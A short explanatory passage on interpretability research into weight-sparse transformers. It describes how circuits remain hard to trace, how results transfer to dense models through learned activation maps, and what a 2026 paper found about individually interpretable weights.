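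Much remains unexplained even in these models. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. How strongly a node is active sometimes carries information too, so a label such as "inside a list" is incomplete. The six channels at the centre of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

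The results so far don't transfer easily to existing models. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a small ordinary (dense) model, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse activation that encodes the type of quotation mark and mapped the change back to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models.
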